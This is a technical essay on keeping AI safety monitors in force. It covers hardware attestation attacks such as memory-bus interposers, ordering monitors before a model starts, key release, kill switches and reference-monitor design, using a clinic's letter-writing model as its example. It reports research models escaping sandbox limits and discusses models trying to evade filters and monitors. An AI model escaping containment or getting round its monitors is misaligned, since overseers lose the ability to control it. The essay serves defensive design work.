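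AMD does not consider this a new problem. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that the first step has been impossible on updated firmware since 2021, and the company told the researchers that the second needed no action because it depended on the first. But an attacker who controls the machine can reinstall the old firmware, because the ROM accepts outdated versions. AMD designed the version-dependent keys to expose such rollbacks. AMD's response is adequate for an owner who wants to stay safe and keeps the firmware current. It does not help a health network that suspects the owner, and such a network should probably refuse reports from Milan chips.

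Some flaws near the root can be repaired. AMD reported in a security bulletin that a loader in the processor's ROM checked signatures improperly, so an administrator could install malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD issued an update, and a protected virtual machine can check its attestation report to confirm that the update is installed. This kind of repair works as long as the chip's key is still secret.

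### Tapping the memory

A server's memory sits in separate modules on the motherboard, so somebody with physical access can tap the connections. Processors with a TEE therefore encrypt the protected data. Intel's earlier version for PCs did this thoroughly but covered only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that server chips reached a terabyte by switching to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. They also dropped protection against replay, in which an attacker returns old data in place of new.

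The attacks published in late 2025 exploit these savings with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap worked on the older DDR4 memory and used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX, a TEE for single programs, within 45 minutes. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

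TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated laboratory equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies attestation reports on an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, even when no protected region existed. They also took signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the host.

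Their result for GPUs comes closest to the clinic's case. The team forged Intel's side of the evidence and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A front end for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The GPU's report was genuine, so the team did not need to break the GPU's key. In a similar attack on the clinic, the health network would receive valid processor and GPU reports, but neither would describe the machine answering patients' letters.

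DDRop followed in September 2026. The attack drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new, and the old data still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for one device at $159, excluding labour and research. An attacker can install the device in minutes and then run the attack entirely in software, with no further physical access. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement with its real key, and TDX's stronger integrity mode did not prevent this. A verifier that watches only for stolen keys would therefore miss the attack. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

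GPUs can also be attacked physically. In November 2026 a researcher known as Kate disturbed the power supply of NVIDIA's GA100, an older data-centre chip, and was able to write fuses that NVIDIA had locked. Kate used this to restore memory and computing units that the company had disabled. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* mentions no extracted attestation key, and the chip is two generations older than Blackwell. But designs such as Caliptra keep secrets and version minimums in fuses, and this attack shows that a locked fuse may be less permanent than its specification implies.

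### Whether physical attacks scale

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks on the memory bus are outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

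A sensible argument for excluding physical attacks is that they do not scale. The attacker must get into a guarded building, open a machine and leave unnoticed, then repeat this for each machine. A clinic that rents from a careful hosting company and fears only thieves can reasonably accept that argument.

The argument that physical attacks are hard to scale is much weaker for attestation. Every Intel chip has its own key, so a leak exposes only one chip's identity, but a verifier cannot tell whether a given report came from a stolen key. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". An attacker may have to visit a thousand machines to read their secrets, but may need to visit only one to forge reports for all of them, if the verifier accepts any genuine chip and doesn't notice that every report carries the same chip's identity. A verifier that counts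 how many machines claim each identity can partly prevent this.

The argument also assumes that the person who controls the building is not the suspect. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The health network asks the clinic for a report because it wants that separation. However, the clinic's owner can work on the server undisturbed every night and has only one server to alter. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in deployed systems, where server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. The DDRop team adds other people who might gain access, such as technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and authorities with legal powers to demand access.

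So the exclusion may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the host, but not to the health network, or to a regulator checking an AI company in the company's own data centre. The hardware still makes cheating harder, because an operator who could otherwise switch off a filter by editing a file has to commit deliberate fraud with special equipment. At a large company, several employees would probably know about it. That should stop most careless operators and some dishonest ones.

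### Inventories, second roots and seals

The lasting fix is memory encryption that varies with each write and detects old data. This requires new processors, since Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in existing ones. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with large memories needs more research, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. In the meantime, verifiers can ask for evidence about where a machine is and who has been near it.

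A hardware inventory lists the chips that somebody vouches for. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report, which adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from an unlisted chip is then useless, and the organisation can remove a compromised machine from the list without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

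Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the listed machines. That is reasonable if a hosting company signs the inventory for a server that the clinic rents. If the clinic signs the inventory for a server in its own back office, the health network has only the word of the party it is trying to check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what the network needs. Several independent organisations keep a shared registry of chips and their locations, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Their evidence can include a visit by a member or tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai treats these measures as burdens that the simpler design avoids, but they are justified when the operator is the party being checked. However, a witness can confirm only where a machine was on the day of the visit, and someone could fit an interposer within minutes after the witness leaves.

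The server's location also affects the security of the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's report while the client sent its data to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp among those affected. Sakurai argues that when the report includes the connection's certificate, the attack works only if a private key leaks, which under the paper's assumptions requires a physical attack. If so, the health network's defense against a borrowed report, which is to accept only a connection whose key appears in the report, also depends on the second premise.

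A second root of trust, from a different manufacturer, would force a forger to break two chips. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.05², or 0.25 percent. But independence is hard to achieve when both chips are on the same motherboard, because an attacker who can physically reach one can reach the other. Each root's report must also identify the other root. In the TEE.fail experiments, NVIDIA's GPU was a second root, but it gave no protection because the attackers could use a report from a GPU elsewhere.

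The Data Center Execution Assurance proposal ties the processor's report to a TPM on the same host that the cloud provider vouches for. Sakurai objects that a TPM has its own vulnerabilities and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a signed report. That delay hardly matters for a check at start-up. The vulnerabilities would matter more if a report from either chip were enough to verify the machine, but a verifier can require both. For the clinic, a second device that belongs to the health network and is outside the owner's control would be more independent.

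Tamper evidence covers the time between inspections. An inspector can put numbered seals on the server's case and check them at the next visit. This would expose a crude interposer, but perhaps not a patient owner who can replace a seal. Sensors inside the chip are harder to defeat. AMD has announced a family of specialised chips with a protective layer bonded to the back. The layer detects physical attacks, and the chip will not start if somebody removes it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD does not call the chips tamper-proof. These chips are not server processors, and a shield on the chip would not by itself reveal a device fitted to the memory slots.

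### When the program under protection is the adversary

Confidential computing assumes a trusted program on an untrusted machine. Sakurai states that once attestation has accepted a program's measurements, the verifier treats the program as trustworthy. But a learned system can pass attestation without being trustworthy. The clinic may have an honest owner, a sound chip and an approved model that still tries to get around its filter.

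A supplier who distrusts the model needs a second boundary inside the TEE, between the model and the filter. The TEE keeps the host out of the protected region, but it doesn't separate the model from the filter if both run inside it. The encryption that protects patients' letters from the host also hides the model's activity from any security tool that the host runs.

The limit on physical attacks is more convincing when the attacker is a model, because a model cannot fit an interposer unless it persuades or deceives a person into doing so. Software attacks don't require that help. Fabricked and Mior require control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a model with that much control over its host could in principle try them. Neither attack involved a model as the adversary, but the models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July show that some can get past the limits of the environment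 their developers set up. Technical skill is also less of an obstacle than it was for earlier malicious programs. Kate had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design the board for the attack on the GA100.

A restart may not return the server to a clean state either. On a new server, start-up checks need to guard against only people and faults, but after six months of service they must also guard against anything the model did in that time. If the model ever gained administrative rights, it could have restored an old signed bootloader or changed the firmware, and the change would take effect at the next start-up. The start-up chain must therefore treat everything the previous session could have written to, including the flash chip, as possibly hostile. The clinic's supplier can reduce this risk by giving the model no route to the server's management controller.

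## Starting the monitor before the model

A server with sound hardware and an accurate start-up record can still let the model answer letters before its filter is ready. If the clinic's filter has the right hash but runs out of memory while loading, the record shows no problem and the model starts without it. The third premise, that the model cannot start before the monitor, therefore requires a mechanism that blocks the model until the monitor is ready. This can be the program that launches the model, a key that decrypts its weights, a wrapper around it, or a permission check before each output.

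### A launcher that starts the monitor first

The most direct method extends the boot chain. Secure boot usually ends at the kernel, and *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, notes that the weights of robot-control models typically load later and need their own check. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires AI chips to verify their own start-up and store the measurements, but this shows only that a chip started with authorised firmware. Somebody still has to build the steps from the kernel to the model. On the clinic's server, these steps could run as follows.

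1. The firmware, the bootloader and the kernel start in turn, each after the previous stage has checked its signature.
2. The kernel checks and starts a small launcher, the only program with permission to read the weights or run the inference program.
3. The launcher checks the filter, the action gate and their settings, then starts both.
4. It sends each of them a test, such as a letter containing medication advice that the filter must hold back.
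5. If both pass, it starts the inference program, which loads the activation probe along with the weights.
6. It opens the queue of patients' letters.

If the filter file is damaged, the sequence stops at step 3 and the model does not start. The probe starts after the other monitors because it has nothing to read until the model is in memory. The probe only has to be in place before the first letter arrives.

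Ordinary service managers, such as the systemd software on most Linux servers, can enforce part of this order but are easy to misconfigure. One systemd setting makes the model wait until systemd has tried to start the filter, but the model then starts even if the filter failed. A second setting, combined with the first, lets the model start only if the filter started successfully. A third also stops the model if the filter stops later. By default, systemd counts the filter as started once its process exists, even if it hasn't finished loading its rules. A supplier who chose only the first setting could have caused the forty unfiltered replies on the morning after the power cut.

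*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that approved system software can constrain what a chip does for as long as it runs, so a rule in the launcher stays in force while secure boot is enabled. The paper counts switching off an optional secure boot as tampering, which the hardware should at least make visible. But a boot chain protects only the machine it runs on, so the clinic's owner could copy the weights to a second computer and run them there without a launcher.

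### Withholding the key to the weights

Encrypting the weights makes such a copy useless without the decryption key. Under conditional key release, a machine gets that key only after its attestation matches the reference values. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by Confidential AI, which sells the method, describes the steps. The same steps work for the clinic with one addition.

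The supplier sends the clinic an encrypted file of weights. It gives the key and a policy listing the approved software to a key broker, a program that runs in its own protected virtual machine. When the clinic's server starts, its protected virtual machine loads and tests the filter and the action gate, which is the added step, and only then sends the broker an attestation report. If the report matches the policy, the broker returns the key in a form that only the clinic's virtual machine can read. The weights are readable only in protected memory, and the inference program loads them from there.

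This enforces the order only if the policy lists the monitor. Confidential AI gives the example of a company that licenses an expensive model and fears that a customer will copy it. A policy written for that purpose might list only the inference program, and the broker would then release the key to a server with no filter. Listing the filter isn't enough either, because a measured filter may have crashed. The measured software must also include the program that tests the filter and then requests the key.

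Confidential AI also ran into a problem with containers, which are packaged programs that start after the machine has booted. The attestation covers the whole machine at launch, so two containers with different code on the same machine present the same report. With that report alone, an unfiltered inference program could collect the key intended for the filtered one. The company therefore gave each workload an identity. A container that runs the approved program with different start-up arguments now gets no key. This would catch a filter started with its blocking turned off, provided the policy ties the filter to the model.

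In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for these exchanges. The model's builder signs the conditions under which the weights may be decrypted. As Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it, the protected workload requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The attestation ties that challenge to a measurement of the workload and to a temporary key for the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, freshness and any revocations before it encrypts the weights' key for that workload alone. The builder can withdraw access later, but this may not affect a machine that already holds the weights in memory until it next needs the key.

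OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The 91 tests in the public suite check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows its specification, but learning anything about the hardware would require a separate test on the actual server. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard also shares the weakness of the second premise, because the broker cannot tell a genuine chip's signature from one made with a stolen key.

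A more basic difficulty for the clinic is that its model is open-weight, so the owner can get the original weights unencrypted. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA say that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards, which are "no longer universally enforceable". Key release can protect a version that the supplier has trained further, but the owner could use the public one instead. The supplier would do better to withhold something the owner can't download, such as the password for the health network's calendar. Without it, an unfiltered model could still write letters but couldn't change any appointments.

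### A wrapper that loads the model or agent as data

In this arrangement, the hardware measures a program that includes the filter, and that program then takes the model or agent as input. Jin and colleagues designed their proof-of-guardrail system, which works this way, to catch developers who, through negligence or malice, skip a public guardrail, misconfigure it or substitute a weaker version while claiming to run the original.

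The team rented one machine from Amazon Web Services with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's type of TEE. The wrapper is a single image file containing a minimal Linux kernel, the guardrail and its configuration, the supporting libraries and a start-up script. Once the platform has measured the image, the script cuts the enclave off from the network except through its own proxies, registers the guardrail and finally runs the agent, which is based on the open-source program OpenClaw. The only language model endpoint the agent can find is a local proxy server, which forwards its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet and applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. Moving the agent to the start of the script would change the image and therefore its hash, as editing the guardrail did in the team's tamper tests.

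GPT-5.1 was running in a data centre long before the enclave started, so the wrapper delays only the agent's access to it. At the clinic, the model is on the server's own disk, and the wrapper would first start the filter and the action gate, then check the weights against a hash stored in the image, load them, and pass every letter and reply through the filter. The supplier's private instructions to the model could come last, as plain text that cannot run as a program.

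The slowdown of 25 to 38 percent matters less when measured in seconds. A check by Llama Guard took an average of 0.55 seconds inside the enclave and 0.42 outside it. Loki, a fact-checking guardrail that searches the web for each claim, took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Signing the proof added a tenth of a second. Patients waiting for a letter would not notice these delays. The percentages are also rough, because the times for single replies varied widely. The largest percentage slowdown added about 0.8 seconds to the average time to write a reply, while the spread of reply times inside the enclave was about 1.7 seconds.

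The enclave's machine costs roughly $1,680 a year, about 18 times the $91 for the small machine that suffices for the agent alone, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime has to stay in memory. For most operators, the increase would be less of a burden than this comparison implies. A clinic that already owns a server large enough for a language model, for example, would hardly notice the addition.

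The proof of startup order depends on Amazon's hypervisor measuring the image correctly, so a health network that accepted it would be trusting the hosting company. In the Telegram demonstration, the agent also requests its own proof through a tool, and that version signs only the answer. At the clinic, a signed "Yes, that is fine" about moving an appointment could be presented as the answer to a question about doubling a dose. The full protocol prevents this by signing both the question and the answer.

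### Permission before each output

In the remaining method, the inference engine (the software and GPUs that run the model) requests permission every time it is about to produce output, not only at startup. OpenAI announced a system of this kind on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research workload that runs a model.

An incident in September had shown the need for it. A research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as intended. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The monitor was working, but nothing connected its alert to the model's output.

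The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes how the switch works. A new job obtains an identifier from Control Room. Each time the job requests output, it passes the identifier to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room whether anyone has stopped the job and, if so, refuses the request. Raj reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star", so the approved cases may be less rigorous than those in aviation.

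OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes often, whereas the engines have a few uniform routes that every request must take. The check works even if the job's code does nothing to support it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own process may keep running after a stop, without further output from the model. A script the model wrote earlier could presumably keep running too.

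A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system caches permissions, storing and reusing them briefly to handle the volume of requests. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for several letters or a long series of commands. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to intervene, and in September that decision took longer than the stop itself.

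If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it is running again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this fail-closed mode already covered research on OpenAI's frontier models when the company announced the system, and was to reach the rest within days. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false.

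OpenAI's published account describes a software control, not a hardware-rooted one. An administrator who installed an engine without the permission check would get output from it, and OpenAI guards against this by continually searching for models running outside the system. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued in 2025 for safeguards built into the hardware. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, Ho criticizes software safety work for assuming that the hardware will work as expected and that someone can always shut it off.

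Key release could supply the missing root. If a broker gave the weights' key only to engines whose measured code includes the permission check, an engine without the check could not decrypt the model. Control Room's published steps establish whether anyone has stopped a job, but not whether a monitor is running. The clinic's permission service would therefore also have to grant a request only if the filter had passed a test within the last few seconds.

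### Restart-based control

Engineers of physical control systems worked on the same ordering problem before language models made it urgent. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) assumes that an attacker can take over a machine's control computer as soon as it goes online. It proposes restarting the computer repeatedly, with a trusted controller running first each time.

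After every restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory with its network and debugging connections off. A simple safety controller steadies the machine while a second task calculates how long the computer can safely run before the next restart. The second task passes that time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. Then the main controller starts and the connections come on. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer whatever its software is doing.

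The calculation relies on the fact that heavy or hot things change slowly. If x is the current state, δ the planned running time, Tᵣ the time a restart takes and S the set of safe states, the central condition is:

Reach(x, attacker, δ + Tᵣ) ⊆ S

An attacker in full control must not be able to bring the machine into an unsafe state before the restart is complete. The safety controller must also be able to recover from whatever state the attacker leaves the machine in. For example, if a warehouse is at 22 degrees and must stay below 30, and its heater can add half a degree a minute, an attacker needs 16 minutes to reach the limit. If a restart takes one minute, the next one must begin within 15 minutes, and somewhat sooner to leave the safety controller room to recover. If the machine is too close to the limit for any running time to be safe, the safety controller keeps control for longer.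 Abdi and colleagues tested their prototype against several emulated attacks on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse.

The clinic can adopt the trusted first program and the independent timer, but it can't rely on inertia for a delay, because a letter leaves in under a second and nobody can recall it. The supplier could add a delay by holding outgoing letters for half an hour on a device that the model can't reach, where a freshly started filter checks them again before they go out.

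The design also assumes that the stored software contains nothing malicious, which can't be relied on with a learned model. Restarting removes an intruder but reloads the same weights, so anything dangerous the model learned in training will still be there after every restart.

### Crashes and empty rule sets

A monitor can start first and still fail an hour later, or start without any rules. The mechanisms cope with this unevenly.

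| What holds the model back | Filter crashes at noon | Filter starts with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Model keeps running unless the launcher also watches the filter | Filter fails its test letter and the model stays off |
| Key release | Model keeps running, because its weights are already in memory | Broker refuses the key if the policy covers the rules |
| Wrapper | Replies stop if each one has to pass through the filter | Hash is wrong if the approved image includes the rules |
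| Permission check | Replies stop when the last cached permission expires, if permission depends on the filter | Replies continue unless permission depends on a test letter |

The safest way to handle crashes is to route every reply through the filter, so that no replies get out if the filter fails. An action gate already works this way. A monitor that runs alongside the model, as many probes and reviewing models do, instead needs a watchdog, which is a timer that triggers an action unless it is regularly reset. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) uses a watchdog in a design with a verified base controller and a more capable but untrusted one. In each cycle, a decision module either accepts the capable controller's command or substitutes the base controller's, and the computer then resets the watchdog. If the software hangs, the watchdog isn't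 reset and the computer restarts.

A missing signal has to trigger the stop. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) points out that a system that restarts only after a crash can stay corrupted until one occurs. A frozen filter may never crash, and a lack of rules would not cause a filter to crash.

An empty rule set is more dangerous because the filter appears to be working normally. Many filters pass any message that no rule blocks, so a filter with no rules passes everything. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when the filter downloads its rules after starting and the download fails. The supplier can make the filter refuse to run with fewer rules than expected, and can include the rules in the measurement. To check the filter's behaviour, the launcher should also send it one forbidden message for each kind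 of content it is supposed to block. It should include a harmless message too, since a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made only of forbidden ones. These tests detect missing rules but don't show whether the existing rules are strong enough.

### Monitors that need the model to run first

Some monitors cannot be built until the model has run. Engineers train an activation probe on a particular model's internal states and set its alarm threshold based on how the probe scores ordinary letters. Taken literally, the rule that the model never runs before its monitor would make the probe impossible to build.

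The guarantee allows this because it concerns what takes effect, not what the model computes. The supplier can run the model on old letters in a closed environment with no network, tools or route to patients, and record its internal states. It then fixes the probe and its threshold, measures both and adds them to the approved configuration. The clinic's server never runs the model without them. The isolation resembles that in Abdi and colleagues' design after each restart, when the outside connections are still off. Isolation can fail, as it did in OpenAI's July tests, so a capable model should have a cruder monitor even in the closed environment, such as a reviewing model that reads only text and needs no calibration on the new model.

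Failures that nobody knew to look for are a harder problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access only after using those failures to build a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. Users can resume the session if the alarm turns out to be false.

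The model had therefore acted without that monitor, and the monitor exists because the model did so. No start-up order could have prevented this. A launcher can require the best monitor approved so far, and a supplier can keep the first uses of a new model small and reversible while people learn what the next monitor should detect.

### Failing closed when people need the service

Every mechanism here relies on refusing to run the model, which can add downtime. Suppose the clinic's model and filter each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently. The model alone would be down for about 9 hours a year. If it must also stop whenever the filter does, the service would be down for about 17.5 hours. A second copy of the filter would remove most of the extra downtime, but not if both copies load the same faulty update. Key release also makes the service depend on the broker. If a server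 restarts at night and the broker is unreachable, the server can't answer letters in the morning.

Safety components can also cause outages. OpenAI reports that in one large failure, a new telemetry service, installed to improve reliability, made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests at once, which overwhelmed the control systems of most of its large clusters. Tests had missed the problem because it was worst in the largest clusters. Even when safety components work, they can use substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its misalignment monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored.

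The case for failing closed is still strong where a model can act, mainly because failing open lets an attacker use any bug that crashes the monitor to get past it. Suppose a malformed letter crashes the clinic's filter. If the system fails closed, the sender has interrupted the service, but if it fails open, the next letter reaches an unprotected model.

Alerts need different handling because even a working monitor will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when its monitoring flags a training run or evaluation, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Letting the work continue in the meantime may be tolerable for a supervised experiment in a sandbox. But the clinic could send dozens of letters in half an hour, so a flagged letter should wait until someone has read it.

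The service can continue when the model is stopped. In the restart-based designs, a simple controller keeps the helicopter in the air. The clinic could similarly use an ordinary program that confirms receipt of each letter, gives the telephone number for urgent cases and passes the letter to the receptionist. This fallback also makes it less tempting to switch the filter off on a busy morning.

Restarting after a stop also needs care. OpenAI reports another incident in which a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling on its servers while automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes took effect at once and removed many inference engines from service for about 30 minutes. A clinic whose filter has been down since midnight faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It should first remove the waiting letters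 that the receptionist has already answered by telephone, then let the rest through a few at a time.

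## Placing filters, gates and interpretability tools so that nothing bypasses them

Even a filter that starts before the model and stops it on failure cannot check a letter that reaches the patient by another route. The fourth premise is that no such route exists. Operating system designers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when people with different security clearances began to share one computer.

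### Anderson's three conditions

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on protecting a computer from users who have legitimate accounts and write hostile programs. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The monitor must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

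Anderson draws the list as a grid. For the clinic's server it might look like this.

| Program or account | Patients' letters | Drafts and booking requests | Filter's rules | Outgoing mail and calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference program, with the model and the probe | Read | Write | None | None |
| Filter | Read | Read and pass on | Read | None |
| Action gate | Sender's name only | Read after the filter passes them | None | Use |
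| Supplier's maintenance account | Read | Write | Write | Use |

The last row is a problem because, under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An account that can send mail directly therefore matters as much to security as the gate does. The supplier should either remove the account's access to mail and the calendar or make it go through the gate.

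Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction, even when acting for a user. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. Several teams had already broken into it.

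The concept assumes, among other things, working hardware, a guarded building and reliable identification of users. For the clinic, the second premise covers the hardware and the building.

### What a probe has to read

A filter needs only text and an action gate needs only the proposed action, so either can run as a separate process, in its own virtual machine, or on a small computer between the server and the clinic's network. If the server's only network cable ends at that computer, the supplier can visually confirm that there is no other wired route.

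A probe needs more. After each layer of its calculation, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In a typical model with eight billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The simplest kind of probe computes a score from it:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of the same length whose values were fixed by training, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose h is (2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, −1, 0.4) and b is −2. The score is 1 + 1 + 1.2 − 2 = 1.2, so a probe that flags scores above zero would flag this token. A hidden state of (1, 1, 2) would score −1.7 and pass.

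The probe needs about four thousand multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for the model itself, and it fits in eight kilobytes. But the probe, or the code that passes it hidden states, has to run inside the inference program, usually on the GPU.

The supplier could copy the hidden states to a separate machine and compute the scores there. At 50 tokens a second, one layer produces about 400 kilobytes a second and all 32 layers about 13 megabytes, which an ordinary network can carry. This would protect w and b from faults in the inference program, but that program would stay in the trusted computing base, because the separate machine can't verify that the numbers it receives are the ones the model used. A filter avoids this problem because the text it examines can be the same text the patient receives, whatever the inference program does internally.

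### Always invoked

That holds only if the filter sits on the route itself. Some systems send a copy of each draft to the filter, wait for a yes or no, and leave the inference program to send the letter. The program could then send a different version from the one the filter approved, perhaps because of a bug in how it handles attachments. To prevent this, the clinic's filter should itself pass on the copy it checked.

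For the action gate, the condition means that nothing else can change the calendar. The supplier can arrange this by giving the calendar password only to the gate. Any other program that holds the password, such as an old script for exporting appointments, could change the calendar without going through the gate.

The probe can also miss text because inference programs commonly save time by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. If the model first answers a patient's letter and then handles a booking request in the same letter, the program may reuse the stored results instead of recomputing the letter's hidden states, which leaves the probe nothing to read. The supplier can fix this by storing the probe's score with the results, but only someone who knows the inference program well would notice the need.

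A probe also can't block anything, since it only produces a score that another component has to act on. The action gate could refuse any letter that arrives without a score, so that no letters would be sent if the probe were missing.

### Tamper-proof

If the filter and the gate run as separate processes, the operating system protects their memory, and the supplier can make their settings read-only for every account the model uses. Running them on a separate machine protects them better, because a fault in the server's operating system doesn't give access to that machine. The person who owns both machines can still alter either one, so the health network wants attestation from both.

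*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) turns this into a requirement for controlling AI agents. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which publishes the gate they describe. The gate must run in its own process and sit on the only route to the action. It must also fail closed, both for a single request and for the whole system, so that the agent will not start without it. Every approval must leave a signed record that outsiders can check, using a key the gate does not hold. Anderson's conditions do not include this last requirement, which helps if someone takes over the gate.

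An ordinary probe can't meet the first requirement because it shares memory with the inference program, and a bug that writes to the wrong address could change w without stopping anything. One advantage of sharing is that the probe and the model stop together if the program crashes. But the supplier can't repair the probe without restarting the model. If an update changes the inference program's numerical precision, the hidden states shift slightly and the supplier has to recheck the alarm threshold.

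Special hardware could separate a model from the software that supervises it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a machine, so far only a design, in which the model has its own processor cores and memory. The supervising software runs on other cores, which can pause the model and read its memory, but the model has no wiring to reach them. Before an administrator loads a model, a control terminal uses remote attestation to confirm that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and is running the approved supervisor.

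### Small enough to verify

An action gate or a filter that looks for the names of medicines can be a few hundred lines of code. But many filters are learned models, and nobody can completely analyse eight billion weights. For those filters, only the surrounding program can meet Anderson's third condition. The probe's formula is one line, but the inference program and GPU libraries it relies on can run to millions of lines, far more than the operating system that Anderson rejected.

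Small gates are suited to formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property on every input. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied it to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their proof makes no assumption about the model's behaviour. It treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that the framework handles every possible sequence of them correctly:

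for all a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

At step i, the framework is in state sᵢ, the model requests action aᵢ, the framework produces effect eᵢ and its state becomes sᵢ₊₁. The policy Π is true when the step is permitted. A rejected request counts as a step with no effect. The proof is by induction, so it is enough to show that the starting state is sound and that no single action can lead from a sound state to a forbidden effect.

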